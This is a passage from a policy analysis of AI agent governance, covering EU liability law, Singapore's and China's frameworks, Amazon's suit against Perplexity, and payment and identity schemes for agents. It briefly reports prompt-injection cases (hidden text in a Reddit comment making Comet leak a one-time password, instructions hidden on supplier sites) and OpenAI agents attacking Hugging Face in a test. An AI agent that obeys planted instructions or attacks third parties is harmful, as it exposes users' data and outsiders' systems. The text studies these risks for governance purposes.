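The Act also applies only partly to testing. It exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research (text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and another exemption covers most testing before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a similar incident in Europe might fall outside many of the rules. The code of practice does ask signatories to manage systemic risks during development and to report a serious cybersecurity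 breach to the AI Office within five days, though that report would not necessarily reach the victim.

### Who pays the victim

The AI Act doesn't give victims a right to sue, and fines that the AI Office imposes go to the EU budget. The accountant in the recruiting example would have to rely on other laws.

One candidate is the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused their harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses or the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

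The directive also covers makers of defective components, which can include software and connected digital services. The Toronto company could therefore be liable for a tool even though the AI Act gives it almost no duties. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. This spares the victim much of the many-hands problem. A victim in the EU can also sue the importer or European representative of a foreign manufacturer.

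But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used only for work. A man whose agent deleted his family photographs could have a claim. The accountant could not recover lost salary merely because the agent rejected her, nor could the former customer claim merely because his passport scan went to Seoul. Both might seek compensation under data protection law instead. The accountant could also sue the consultancy under employment law if the agent had discriminated against her.

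The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help in cases like these. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so later that year. People whose losses fall outside the Product Liability Directive must therefore rely mostly on national rules of evidence, which differ between member states.

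## Singapore and China: official frameworks written for agents

Unlike the EU, Singapore and China have published official documents specifically about agents. Singapore's, from January 2026, is voluntary guidance for organisations that use agents, which leaves them to keep track of their own agents. China issued guidelines in May 2026, and Chinese state bodies have also built a national identity system that can link an agent to the person behind it, so the state is gaining a way to trace agents.

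### Singapore's advice to deployers

Singapore's telecoms and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework asks deployers to limit an agent's risks in advance, keep people accountable for it, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly.

A mistake does more damage if the agent can read sensitive data, change records or take irreversible actions. Mistakes are more likely when the task is complex and the agent is free to plan it. An agent exposed to outside websites and messages may also encounter instructions hidden there by an attacker. IMDA therefore advises deployers to give an agent only the tools and data it needs, make it follow a written procedure for routine work and prepare a way to take it offline.

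These criteria cover risks that the EU AI Act misses because it focuses mainly on an agent's purpose. The Berlin travel agent's access to the company's mail and its ability to send documents to strangers would both raise its assessed risk. The Dublin consultancy would have had a good reason to keep the agent out of the mailbox, but no duty to do so.

### An agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online furniture shop in Singapore lets an agent answer complaints and pay refunds. The shop could divide the work among its staff as follows, based on IMDA's suggestions for companies.

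| Decision | Who makes it | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Directors | Refunds only, with no access to staff or supplier records |
| Limits and procedure | Product team | Up to S$100 without approval, and only to the card that paid |
| Protection against attacks | Cybersecurity team | The payment system rejects larger amounts, whatever a customer's message tells the agent to do |
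| Exceptions | A trained employee | Refunds above S$100, and odd patterns such as a fifth claim from one customer |

The shop has to choose the amounts, because IMDA sets none. The framework lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval, which could include every refund. But it also describes agents that need approval only above a fixed amount, and it warns that people who receive too many requests become inattentive.

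Suppose 400 claims arrive each day and the employee needs three minutes to check one. If 40 exceed S$100, she spends two hours a day on approvals. If the shop lowers the limit to S$50 and 160 claims exceed it, she needs eight hours and will probably start approving claims without reading them. IMDA recommends short, clear requests and regular audits of whether human oversight still works. For example, the shop could slip a few false claims into her queue.

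The employee also can't give the agent more authority than she has. If she may approve refunds of up to S$300, she can't let the agent refund S$500. The agent should have its own identity in the shop's systems, tied to a person or department, so the records distinguish its refunds from hers.

Before launch, the shop should test whether the agent completes its tasks, follows the refund policy and uses the payment system correctly. It could then introduce the agent gradually, with the employee approving every refund at first. Automatic alerts should flag unusual behaviour, such as repeated failed payments. The shop should also tell customers what the agent can do and which data it can see. It should train its staff so that they can still judge refund claims without the agent.

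IMDA says that organisations and the people who oversee their agents remain accountable for the agents' actions. If the agent pays the wrong customer, the shop is responsible for the error.

### What contracts and courts have to settle

When the model or the payment software might be at fault, IMDA leaves the division of responsibility to contracts. It advises deployers to agree with suppliers on security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider the project if the contract leaves gaps. If a supplier offers no logs of the agent's actions, the deployer should find another supplier or restrict what the agent does. This advice is sensible for a bank, but a furniture shop usually has to accept an AI lab's standard terms, and the framework gives it no right to better ones.

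Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations stay legally accountable for what their agents do. For example, a customer can sue a shop that uses an agent for a refund owed under the contract of sale. If the shop fails to protect customers' personal data, the data protection regulator can fine it up to S$1 million, or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore if that is higher.

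Singapore's courts have also ruled on automated mistakes. In 2017 software on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, executed trades at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed them the next day. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that Quoine had broken its contract with the trader who profited. Quoine had argued that the trades were a mistake. The court considered what the trader's programmer knew when he wrote the trading program, and found that he had not set out to exploit such an error. That program followed fixed rules, and it is harder to say whose knowledge should count when an agent chooses its own steps.

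### Whether organisations follow voluntary guidance

IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026 with new best practices and case studies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The additions cover systems of several agents, agents bought from others and people's tendency to trust automated systems too much. The case studies show that some organisations use the advice, but companies with few results to report are unlikely to appear in them.

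The best available figures come from a different voluntary scheme. The G7 countries' Hiroshima Process has a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects reports on how they apply it. Russo and Choi (2026), in *Governing agentic AI*, analysed the answers of 31 organisations, 26 of which build or deploy agents. Of those 26:

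- 20 (77%) reported specific ways of identifying risks from agents
- 16 (62%) described how they manage these risks over an agent's lifetime
- 8 (31%) assessed the whole system, including the agent's tools, data and connections

The low figure for whole systems is the most worrying, because a company that tested only the model behind the refund agent would not discover that the payment system had no upper limit. Being small doesn't excuse a company from testing the whole system, since one tiny firm among the reporting organisations checks which tools each AI product can reach and what it could do without a person involved.

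The organisations volunteered and described their own practices, so the figures probably overstate how careful companies are in general. A firm that ignores its agents' risks has little reason to report on them. Only 26 organisations took part, so each one accounts for almost four percentage points. The survey doesn't measure compliance with Singapore's framework or whether the reported practices prevented any harm.

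### Which Chinese rules apply to agents

On 8 May 2026 three Chinese authorities, led by the Cyberspace Administration, issued the Implementation Opinions on agents. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls for high-risk sectors, and self-regulation for the rest. *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, more accurately calls the document guidelines. In the translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, the Opinions "support the formulation of" mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security, which have yet to be written.

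| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms | In force since 2022 |
| Rules on generative AI services for the public | In force since August 2023 |
| Implementation Opinions on agents | Official policy since May 2026 |
| Mandatory standards for agents in sensitive sectors | Planned |
| National platform that registers agents and gives them digital IDs | Planned |
| Broader AI legislation | On the State Council's work plan for 2026 |

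China's 2022 rules already cover some agents. They require filing and a security assessment for algorithms that can influence public opinion, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Both requirements would probably apply to an agent that selects news for millions of people, but not to a shop's refund agent.

The authorities are also promoting the products they want to control. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official names privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as risks, but also cites a government target of more than 70% adoption of agents and similar products by 2027. A regulator with such a target may hesitate to take a popular agent off the market.

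### How an agent proves that someone is behind it

China's identity system is further along than most of these plans. Yifan He, Zhiguang Shan and colleagues (2026) described it in July in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, before a public launch scheduled for the third quarter. They know the system well but are not neutral. The lead author runs a company that helped develop it and owns shares in the operator, and his co-authors work for state bodies involved in it.

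Suppose a restaurant owner in Chengdu wants to ruin a competitor's Saturday. He has an agent reserve all the competitor's tables through a booking platform, and nobody turns up. If the platform accepts only agents with a verified owner, the system works like this:

1. The owner proves his identity once, including a facial check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which controls China's police.
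2. The ministry sends the State Information Center, a separate government body, a reference number that stands for him. It doesn't send his name.
3. The owner installs the Center's software on his own device and links his agent. The agent creates a public key and a secret key, much as a website does to get its certificate.
4. The Center records the public key under his reference number and issues a credential. The credential confirms that a verified person is behind the agent but contains neither his name nor the number.
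5. For each booking, the agent produces a fresh proof from this credential. The platform checks the proof and keeps it.

Companies can link agents too, but they prove their identity through China's register of organisations.

| Party | What it knows | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The owner's name and reference number | Which agents he has |
| State Information Center | His reference number and all the agents linked to it | His name |
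| Booking platform | The agent's public address, its bookings and that a verified person is behind it | Who that person is |
| The other restaurant | The bookings, and the agent's address if it receives a proof | Who that person is |

The researchers call this split-knowledge binding, because neither government body can identify the agent's owner on its own. To identify the owner, a legal authority first orders the Center to provide the agent's reference number, then orders the ministry to match that number to a name. Only the legal authority sees both answers. The platform's stored proofs complete the evidence by connecting the agent to the bookings.

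The other restaurant cannot start this process itself. It has to persuade the police or a court to act, and they may have little interest in a problem that affected one Saturday. This is a drawback of hiding owners' names from businesses, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

### Accountability and surveillance

The design protects owners against companies, because a platform that never receives a name cannot sell it or lose it to a hacker. One of the two government databases lists names and the other lists agents, so a thief who broke into only one could not tell who owns which agent. Commercial systems that reveal the owner to the platform offer less privacy.

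An agent's behaviour can still reveal who owns it. If it books a family's doctor's appointments, the clinic can work out whose agent it is without a government database. Platforms could also combine their records of one agent, because its public address is the same everywhere.

The protection against the state is much weaker. The ministry and the Center belong to the same government, and an authority that orders both to cooperate faces no technical barrier. Nobody tells the owner about a trace. Each body may keep its own log, but no overseer can currently combine the logs to look for abuse. The Center can also see which agents share an owner, so a single order to the ministry would reveal who owns them all.

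A stricter design could divide a secret key among five institutions, so that identifying anyone would be mathematically impossible unless three of them cooperated. He and colleagues concede that this would prevent abuse better, but object that China would have to rebuild its national authentication service and that the state would in practice appoint the institutions. The EU's planned digital wallet lets people decide what to reveal. This protects them better from the state, but it also allows someone who has misused an agent to reveal nothing.

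The paper sets three conditions for a system like China's. The agents' actions must have legal consequences, companies must threaten people's privacy more than the state does, and courts must credibly restrain the authorities that trace agents. The researchers do not say whether China meets them. The last looks doubtful, because Chinese courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party. A shopper who mainly wants to avoid data brokers may gain from the system, but a journalist whose agent collects documents about officials would take a serious risk by using it.

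Accountability also has gaps. The restaurant owner could pay a student to pass the facial check and link the agents, and a trace would then lead to the student instead of the owner. Linking is voluntary under current law, so an agent without a credential can still use any service that doesn't ask for one. Linking becomes less voluntary in practice as more services ask for credentials.

Banning a repeat offender is difficult too. The booking platform can block one agent but will not recognise the same owner's next one, whereas a ship keeps its IMO number even if it is renamed. The State Information Center can block all of an owner's agents without learning the owner's name, and platforms that check proofs would then reject those agents when they next try to book. Only authorised government agencies may request such a block. According to He and colleagues, it remains unsettled which agencies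 qualify, whether the block covers existing agents or only new ones, and how an owner could appeal. A wrongly blocked business could therefore lose the use of all its agents without knowing where to appeal.

### Agents and owners abroad

Singapore's framework covers any organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, even if a foreign company built them. The furniture shop would be as accountable for a refund agent built in Berlin as for one it built itself. But if the Dublin consultancy sent its travel agent to a hotel in Singapore, the hotel could not use the framework to find out who sent it. The agent identity that IMDA recommends helps deployers keep their own records, but there is no public register where outsiders can check it.

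The hotel would learn more from a Chinese credential if it could check one. It could confirm that an agent from Chengdu has a verified owner, but to get the owner's name it would need a Chinese authority to issue orders to two Chinese bodies. If a Chinese platform required proof of ownership, an agent from Dublin would have trouble providing it, because the consultancy appears in no Chinese register.

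As of July 2026, no countries had agreed to recognise each other's agent identities, according to He and colleagues. They argue that a country with strong courts should refuse to trace an agent for a country without them, unless the request meets the first country's legal standards. They expect the market for agents to split between these two groups of countries. This is plausible, because a Singapore court would want to know what will happen to the person it names.

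Distrust makes an agreement less likely. About two weeks before the Opinions appeared, China blocked a foreign company from buying Manus, which makes general-purpose agents. In *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, China Policy interprets the block as a sign that Beijing considers agents strategically sensitive.

Countries also lack more basic forms of cooperation. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which Chinese researchers wrote with contributions from foreign experts, reviewed public information on 24 countries. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses, and cross-border information exchange was particularly weak. A government that did identify a dangerous foreign agent might have no routine way to warn its neighbours. For now, the hotel in Singapore has to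 rely on private identification schemes or turn away agents it cannot identify.

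## Shopping agents: how platforms and payment networks set the terms

Online shops and payment companies already make both choices. Amazon turns away shopping agents that other companies have built. Google, Visa and Mastercard have designed schemes that help a shop recognise an agent or see what its user has allowed it to buy. These companies can write rules, admit agents and stop payments without government approval, but they sometimes need a court to enforce their decisions. Amazon asked a court to keep out an agent made by Perplexity, an AI company, and won in March 2026 but lost on appeal in August.

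### Amazon's claims against Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has a built-in AI agent called the Assistant. A shopper logged in to Amazon can tell the Assistant to find and order a product. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon says that the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause this kind of shopping, but that Perplexity later brought the feature back and disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued on 4 November 2025.

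Amazon's main claim rests on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), Amazon has to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon also made a similar claim under California law.

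Comet's users had agreed to let the agent into their accounts, but Amazon had not. An earlier case supported Amazon's position. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Facebook against Power Ventures, a company to which users had given their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that a platform could withdraw such a company's access even if the users still consented.

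| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2026 | District court, San Francisco | Bars Comet from Amazon accounts while the case continues |
| By 17 March | Ninth Circuit, two judges | Suspends the ban |
| 4 August | Ninth Circuit, three judges | Overturns the ban |
| 10 September | Ninth Circuit | Rejects Amazon's further attempt to restore it |
| By 1 December | District court | Cuts parts of Amazon's amended suit and lets others proceed |

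In March Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon" (*US court blocks Perplexity's AI shopping bot from Amazon*, 2026). The appeals judges instead asked who had entered the accounts.

### Who enters the account

According to Rijo's summary of the appeals court's opinion, Comet works like this:

1. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page on the shopper's screen.
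2. It sends the screenshot to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
4. The browser on the shopper's computer carries out the instruction and contacts Amazon.

Amazon argued that the agent "exists on Perplexity's system" and sends and receives the traffic, even if that traffic passes through the shopper's computer (MLex, *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI*, 2025). Perplexity compared the agent to a browser that fills in a delivery address. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said, "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy" (Reuters report carried by Stockopedia). He suggested another comparison, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity walks in.

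The judges decided that the shopper accesses Amazon's computers and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They relied partly on a brief in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others explained that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the judges also worried that, under Amazon's theory, ordinary shoppers might commit a crime by using an agent.

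The opinion covers only the two computer-access laws and the facts before the court, and it leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the result could change if an agent company's own servers connected to the shop. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, so a court might treat it differently from Comet. ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests, which makes it easier for a shop to recognise, so treating it less favourably would oddly give builders a legal reason to choose the design that is harder to identify.

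Amazon can still write terms of service for its customers. In a comment on McCarthy's post about the ruling, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue shoppers who break them. In his view, if courts enforce every such term, people may incur serious liability by visiting a website without checking its rules, but if courts enforce none, the law doesn't help a shop that has clearly refused an agent.

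### The case in December 2026

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law.

At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Because an employee is plainly a person, this claim could avoid the point on which Amazon lost. By 1 December the judge had cut parts of the suit but let the claims about Comet on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If Amazon can prove that Perplexity's own servers contact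 Amazon's shop when people use Comet on these devices, the reasoning of the August ruling might not protect Perplexity there. The judge has decided only that the surviving claims are good enough to argue, and no court has reached a final judgment on any part of the case.

### Security and competition

On security, Amazon argues that it can't protect an account if it doesn't know who is using it. An agent with a customer's login can order goods and see past orders and addresses, and an attacker can hijack the agent. In August 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that hidden text in a Reddit comment could make Comet read a user's email and give away a one-time password. In November 2026 two Comet users sued Perplexity, alleging that it tracked the websites they visited after they had switched tracking off, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops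 on users who shut off tracking feature*.

Perplexity says Amazon's real worry is its advertising income, since agents "don't have eyeballs" for the ads (quoted in The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*). Amazon earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024. Amazon also has its own shopping agent, Buy for Me, which orders from other companies' websites. It told the district court that its agent differs from Perplexity's and that the comparison is a distraction (Mealey's 2026, *Amazon, Perplexity Wage Battle Over Importance Of Agentic AI Shopping Bots*). Other shops can opt out of Buy for Me, and Amazon wants the same right to keep outside agents off its own site.

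The appeals court gave weight to competition, writing that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon's dispute with Meta mixes security and commercial arguments. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Constantin reports that Amazon accused Muse of not identifying itself and of apparently storing customers' passwords. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords. Meta could answer these security concerns by letting an outsider test its storage. Amazon also complained that Muse bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's shopping pages, which is a commercial concern.

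A shop's conditions for admitting agents help show whether security or competition explains its rule. Security explains the rule well if the shop admits any agent that identifies itself and passes a security test, while competition is the better explanation if it refuses every outside agent but allows its own. Amazon says agents should respect a shop's decision about "whether or not to participate", so it wants to be able to refuse even a safe agent.

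### How a website recognises an agent

Amazon blocked Muse without a court order, but a technical block works only if the shop can recognise the agent. Every browser sends a label with its name, and any program can copy that label. A shop can also check the network address, which helps it identify agents running in a data centre but not Comet, whose requests come from the shopper's home. Puzzles that ask visitors to pick out traffic lights are becoming less useful as agents get better at reading images.

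A signature is harder to fake. Engineers are developing a common method, called Web Bot Auth, at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. It uses pairs of keys, as website certificates do:

1. The agent builder publishes one key at its own web address and keeps the other secret.
2. The agent signs each request with the secret key. The signature names the website and expires soon, so a thief can't use it elsewhere or much later.
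3. The shop, or a security company working for it, looks up the published key and checks the signature.
4. The shop decides whether to admit this builder's agents, and for what.

The signature identifies the builder, but it doesn't show who the user is, what she has allowed or whether the agent is safe. Tang and Saadé want records to show the scope of an agent's permission as well, and want that permission to be revocable if the agent starts behaving suspiciously. Builders also have little reason to sign if a shop treats unsigned agents like ordinary shoppers and turns away the signed ones. Browser makers made website certificates nearly universal, but no single shop can do the same for agent signatures.

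### Who governs MCP and A2A

Agents also need common protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data, such as a shop's catalogue. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in 2025, lets one agent give a task to another, so a shopping agent could ask a courier's agent for a delivery date.

Both companies have since handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. A2A moved in June 2025 and has a steering committee with members from Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and other large companies. MCP followed in December 2025, as part of a new fund that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. MCP's existing maintainers, led by engineers from Anthropic, kept control of technical decisions.

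This arrangement makes it harder for one company to change a protocol to hurt its competitors. But the committees govern only the protocols' text and shared code. They don't inspect the tools that people connect, and they can't disconnect a dangerous agent, because anyone may use the protocols without permission. Shoppers and small shops have no guaranteed vote on the committees.

### A mistaken purchase of $400

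Suppose a photographer in Ohio asks her agent to buy a 35-millimetre lens for her Canon camera, for at most $450. The agent orders the version for Nikon cameras, at $400, and it doesn't fit. In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in September 2025, the purchase would go like this:

1. The photographer signs a permission on her phone, called an intent mandate. It says what she wants, how much the agent may spend and when the permission expires.
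2. The agent finds a lens. The shop fills a basket, states the price and signs it.
3. If the photographer is available, she sees the basket and signs it too. If not, the agent goes ahead under her first permission.
4. The card network and her bank receive a payment mandate, which tells them that an agent took part and whether she was there to approve.
5. The bank accepts the payment, refuses it or asks her to confirm it.

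The shop can check that the signatures are valid and that the permission has not expired. It would probably miss the mistake, because the permission says "Canon" in ordinary language, which the shop's software would have to interpret. If the shop has doubts, it may ask the photographer to confirm the basket, but each question could lose it a sale.

Visa and Mastercard concentrate on other parts of the purchase.

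| | Google's AP2 | Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Mastercard's Agent Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Prove what the user allowed | Let the shop recognise an approved agent | Tie a substitute card number to one agent |
| What reveals the agent | The signed mandates | A signed web request that states whether the agent is browsing or paying | The substitute number and the agent's registration |
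| Who admits agents | Shops and payment companies, with their own lists | Visa, then the shop | Mastercard, then the shop |
| Who pays for a mistake | Left to card rules and law | Visa's card rules and law | Mastercard's card rules and law |

A shop could combine these schemes, since a signed request can identify the agent when it arrives and a mandate can record the purchase. Mastercard's substitute number also limits the damage from theft, because the network can cancel it without replacing the photographer's card. None of the three schemes would reliably detect that the lens doesn't fit the photographer's camera.

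### Who bears the loss

The photographer should first try to return the lens. If the shop refuses, she can ask her bank to reverse the payment. The shop's bank can contest the reversal, and if the banks can't agree, the card network decides. Two common grounds for a reversal are that the cardholder never authorised the payment and that the goods differ from their description. Neither fits well, because she authorised the agent to buy a lens and the shop sent what the agent ordered.

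Her case depends on what she signed. If she approved a basket that listed a Nikon, she will probably lose. If she signed only the first permission, she can point out that the agent ignored it. AP2's records would help her prove this, but they don't make anyone pay. It seems fairest for the agent builder to pay, but card disputes are between banks and shops, so she would have to bring a separate claim against the builder, whose terms may exclude it.

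Consumer law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, and the networks' own policies usually reduce this to zero. A use is unauthorised if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. For debit cards, the limit can rise to $500 or more if the customer reports a theft late. The debit protections also don't cover payments made by someone the customer gave her card to, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments.

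These laws assume that a person made the payment. If a court followed the reasoning in the Perplexity case and treated the agent as the photographer's tool, the purchase would be her own and the $50 limit wouldn't help her. The appeals court did not decide this, and another court could find that an agent has no authority beyond its instructions. Under state laws on electronic transactions, software can already make a binding contract without a person reviewing it, which favours the shop.

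| What went wrong | Card network rules | US consumer law |
|---|---|---|
| She approved the wrong lens | Probably her loss | Probably her loss |
| The agent ignored her permission | Unclear | Unclear |
| A thief used her card details | The shop's loss, or her bank's if it had verified the payment | At most $50 is hers with a credit card |
| An attacker hijacked her agent | Unclear, though it resembles theft | Probably at most $50 with a credit card, but untested |
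| The shop sent a different lens | The shop's loss | She can dispute the charge |

No court seems to have ruled on a mistaken purchase under any of these schemes. Banks may refund small amounts to keep their customers, so the first rulings could take years. The law is a little clearer when the shop's agent, rather than the buyer's, makes the mistake. A Canadian tribunal made an airline pay a customer $812.02 after the airline's chatbot misstated the policy on bereavement fares.

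### The Coalition for Secure AI's division of tasks

That case appears in the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (26 May 2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose founders include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The framework is meant to settle such questions before something goes wrong, and it describes eight roles.

| Role | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| Model provider | Test the model and publish its known weaknesses |
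| Agent platform or framework provider | Take the main responsibility for safe use of tools |
| Application developer | Check inputs and outputs, control access and support the safe use of tools |
| Data provider | Check the quality and origin of data |
| Model-serving company | Run the model securely and monitor its outputs |
| AI platform provider | Secure the computers and report incidents on them |
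| Governance staff | Set acceptable risks, check compliance and plan for incidents |
| User | Follow the rules for use and report anything odd |

The framework's main principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. In its example, an attacker tricks a customer-service chatbot into revealing personal data. The model provider is responsible for the model's weakness to such tricks, the platform for keeping customers' systems separate, and the application developer for the missing access controls. The company that deployed the chatbot is responsible for deciding which data it could access.

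This gives investigators a useful list of what to check. It helps the victim less, because accountability is split among four parties and none of them is accountable for the whole. The principle is also hard to apply to mistakes that arise between components, like the misdirected passport scan. The eight roles also leave out the shop and the card network on the other side of a purchase.

The framework has no legal force. CoSAI says it complements existing standards and laws, and does not itself require the compliance controls it mentions. Two companies could make it binding between themselves by writing it into a contract. A large bank could insist on such a contract, but the photographer can't negotiate with the company that built her agent.

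### Whether the state has to build any of this

Chan, a researcher at GovAI, argues in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure* that companies have good reasons to build most of this infrastructure themselves. Chan reasons that people prefer agents they can control, so builders will offer spending limits and ways to undo mistakes. Websites want to admit useful agents and keep out harmful ones, so they will pay for tools that distinguish between the two.

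But customers rarely choose an agent because it makes the whole economy safer, so companies have less reason to manage risks that spread across many users. Chan gives the example of several businesses that use the same agent to order stock. An attacker who hides one instruction on a supplier's website could hijack the agent at every one of these businesses. Shared monitoring could reveal the pattern, and an emergency brake could halt the orders, but competitors may not want to share their data. After the 1987 stock market crash, the federal markets regulator standardised the rules for halting trade.

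Chan finds only one gap that clearly requires the state: if an agent has to present an official identity document, a government must provide a way to verify it. He thinks governments should watch the other gaps and step in if private systems fail. He warns that governments may lack the skill to build such systems, and that people may avoid using them for fear of surveillance, a reasonable fear in the case of China's agent identities.

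The evidence from shopping supports much of Chan's argument. Google, Visa and Mastercard built their schemes without a government order, and the schemes include the spending limits and identity checks he expected. He also seems right about risks that spread. AP2 can limit what one agent spends, but it was not designed to detect a thousand agents making the same unusual purchase.

Chan's case looks weaker on fair treatment. He saw no clear evidence yet that companies would build systems that favour certain agents, and recommended monitoring. Amazon has since blocked Muse while running an agent of its own. Amazon's security concerns may be genuine, so this doesn't prove unfair treatment, but someone other than Amazon has to judge those concerns. The courts have also had to decide whose permission counts, and who pays for the lens will have to be decided by law. Companies can build the technology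 for both, but they lack the authority to settle either question for everyone.

Competition authorities have begun with a similar dispute. Meta, which Amazon now shuts out, had decided to bar competing AI assistants from WhatsApp's service for businesses. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into that decision, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban. Such investigations could eventually limit a large shop's freedom to refuse agents, but they concern a messaging service, and a shop may have better security reasons for doing so.

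Britain's Competition and Markets Authority advised businesses in March 2026 that they are responsible for what their AI agents do to customers, even if another company supplied the agent. The authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. Its advice does not cover mistakes by a shopper's own agent, and American regulators do not seem to have written a rule for those either. Congress set the $50 limit on cardholders' liability for unauthorized charges in 1970, when credit cards were still fairly new, and it could decide just as early who pays when an agent does not follow its instructions.
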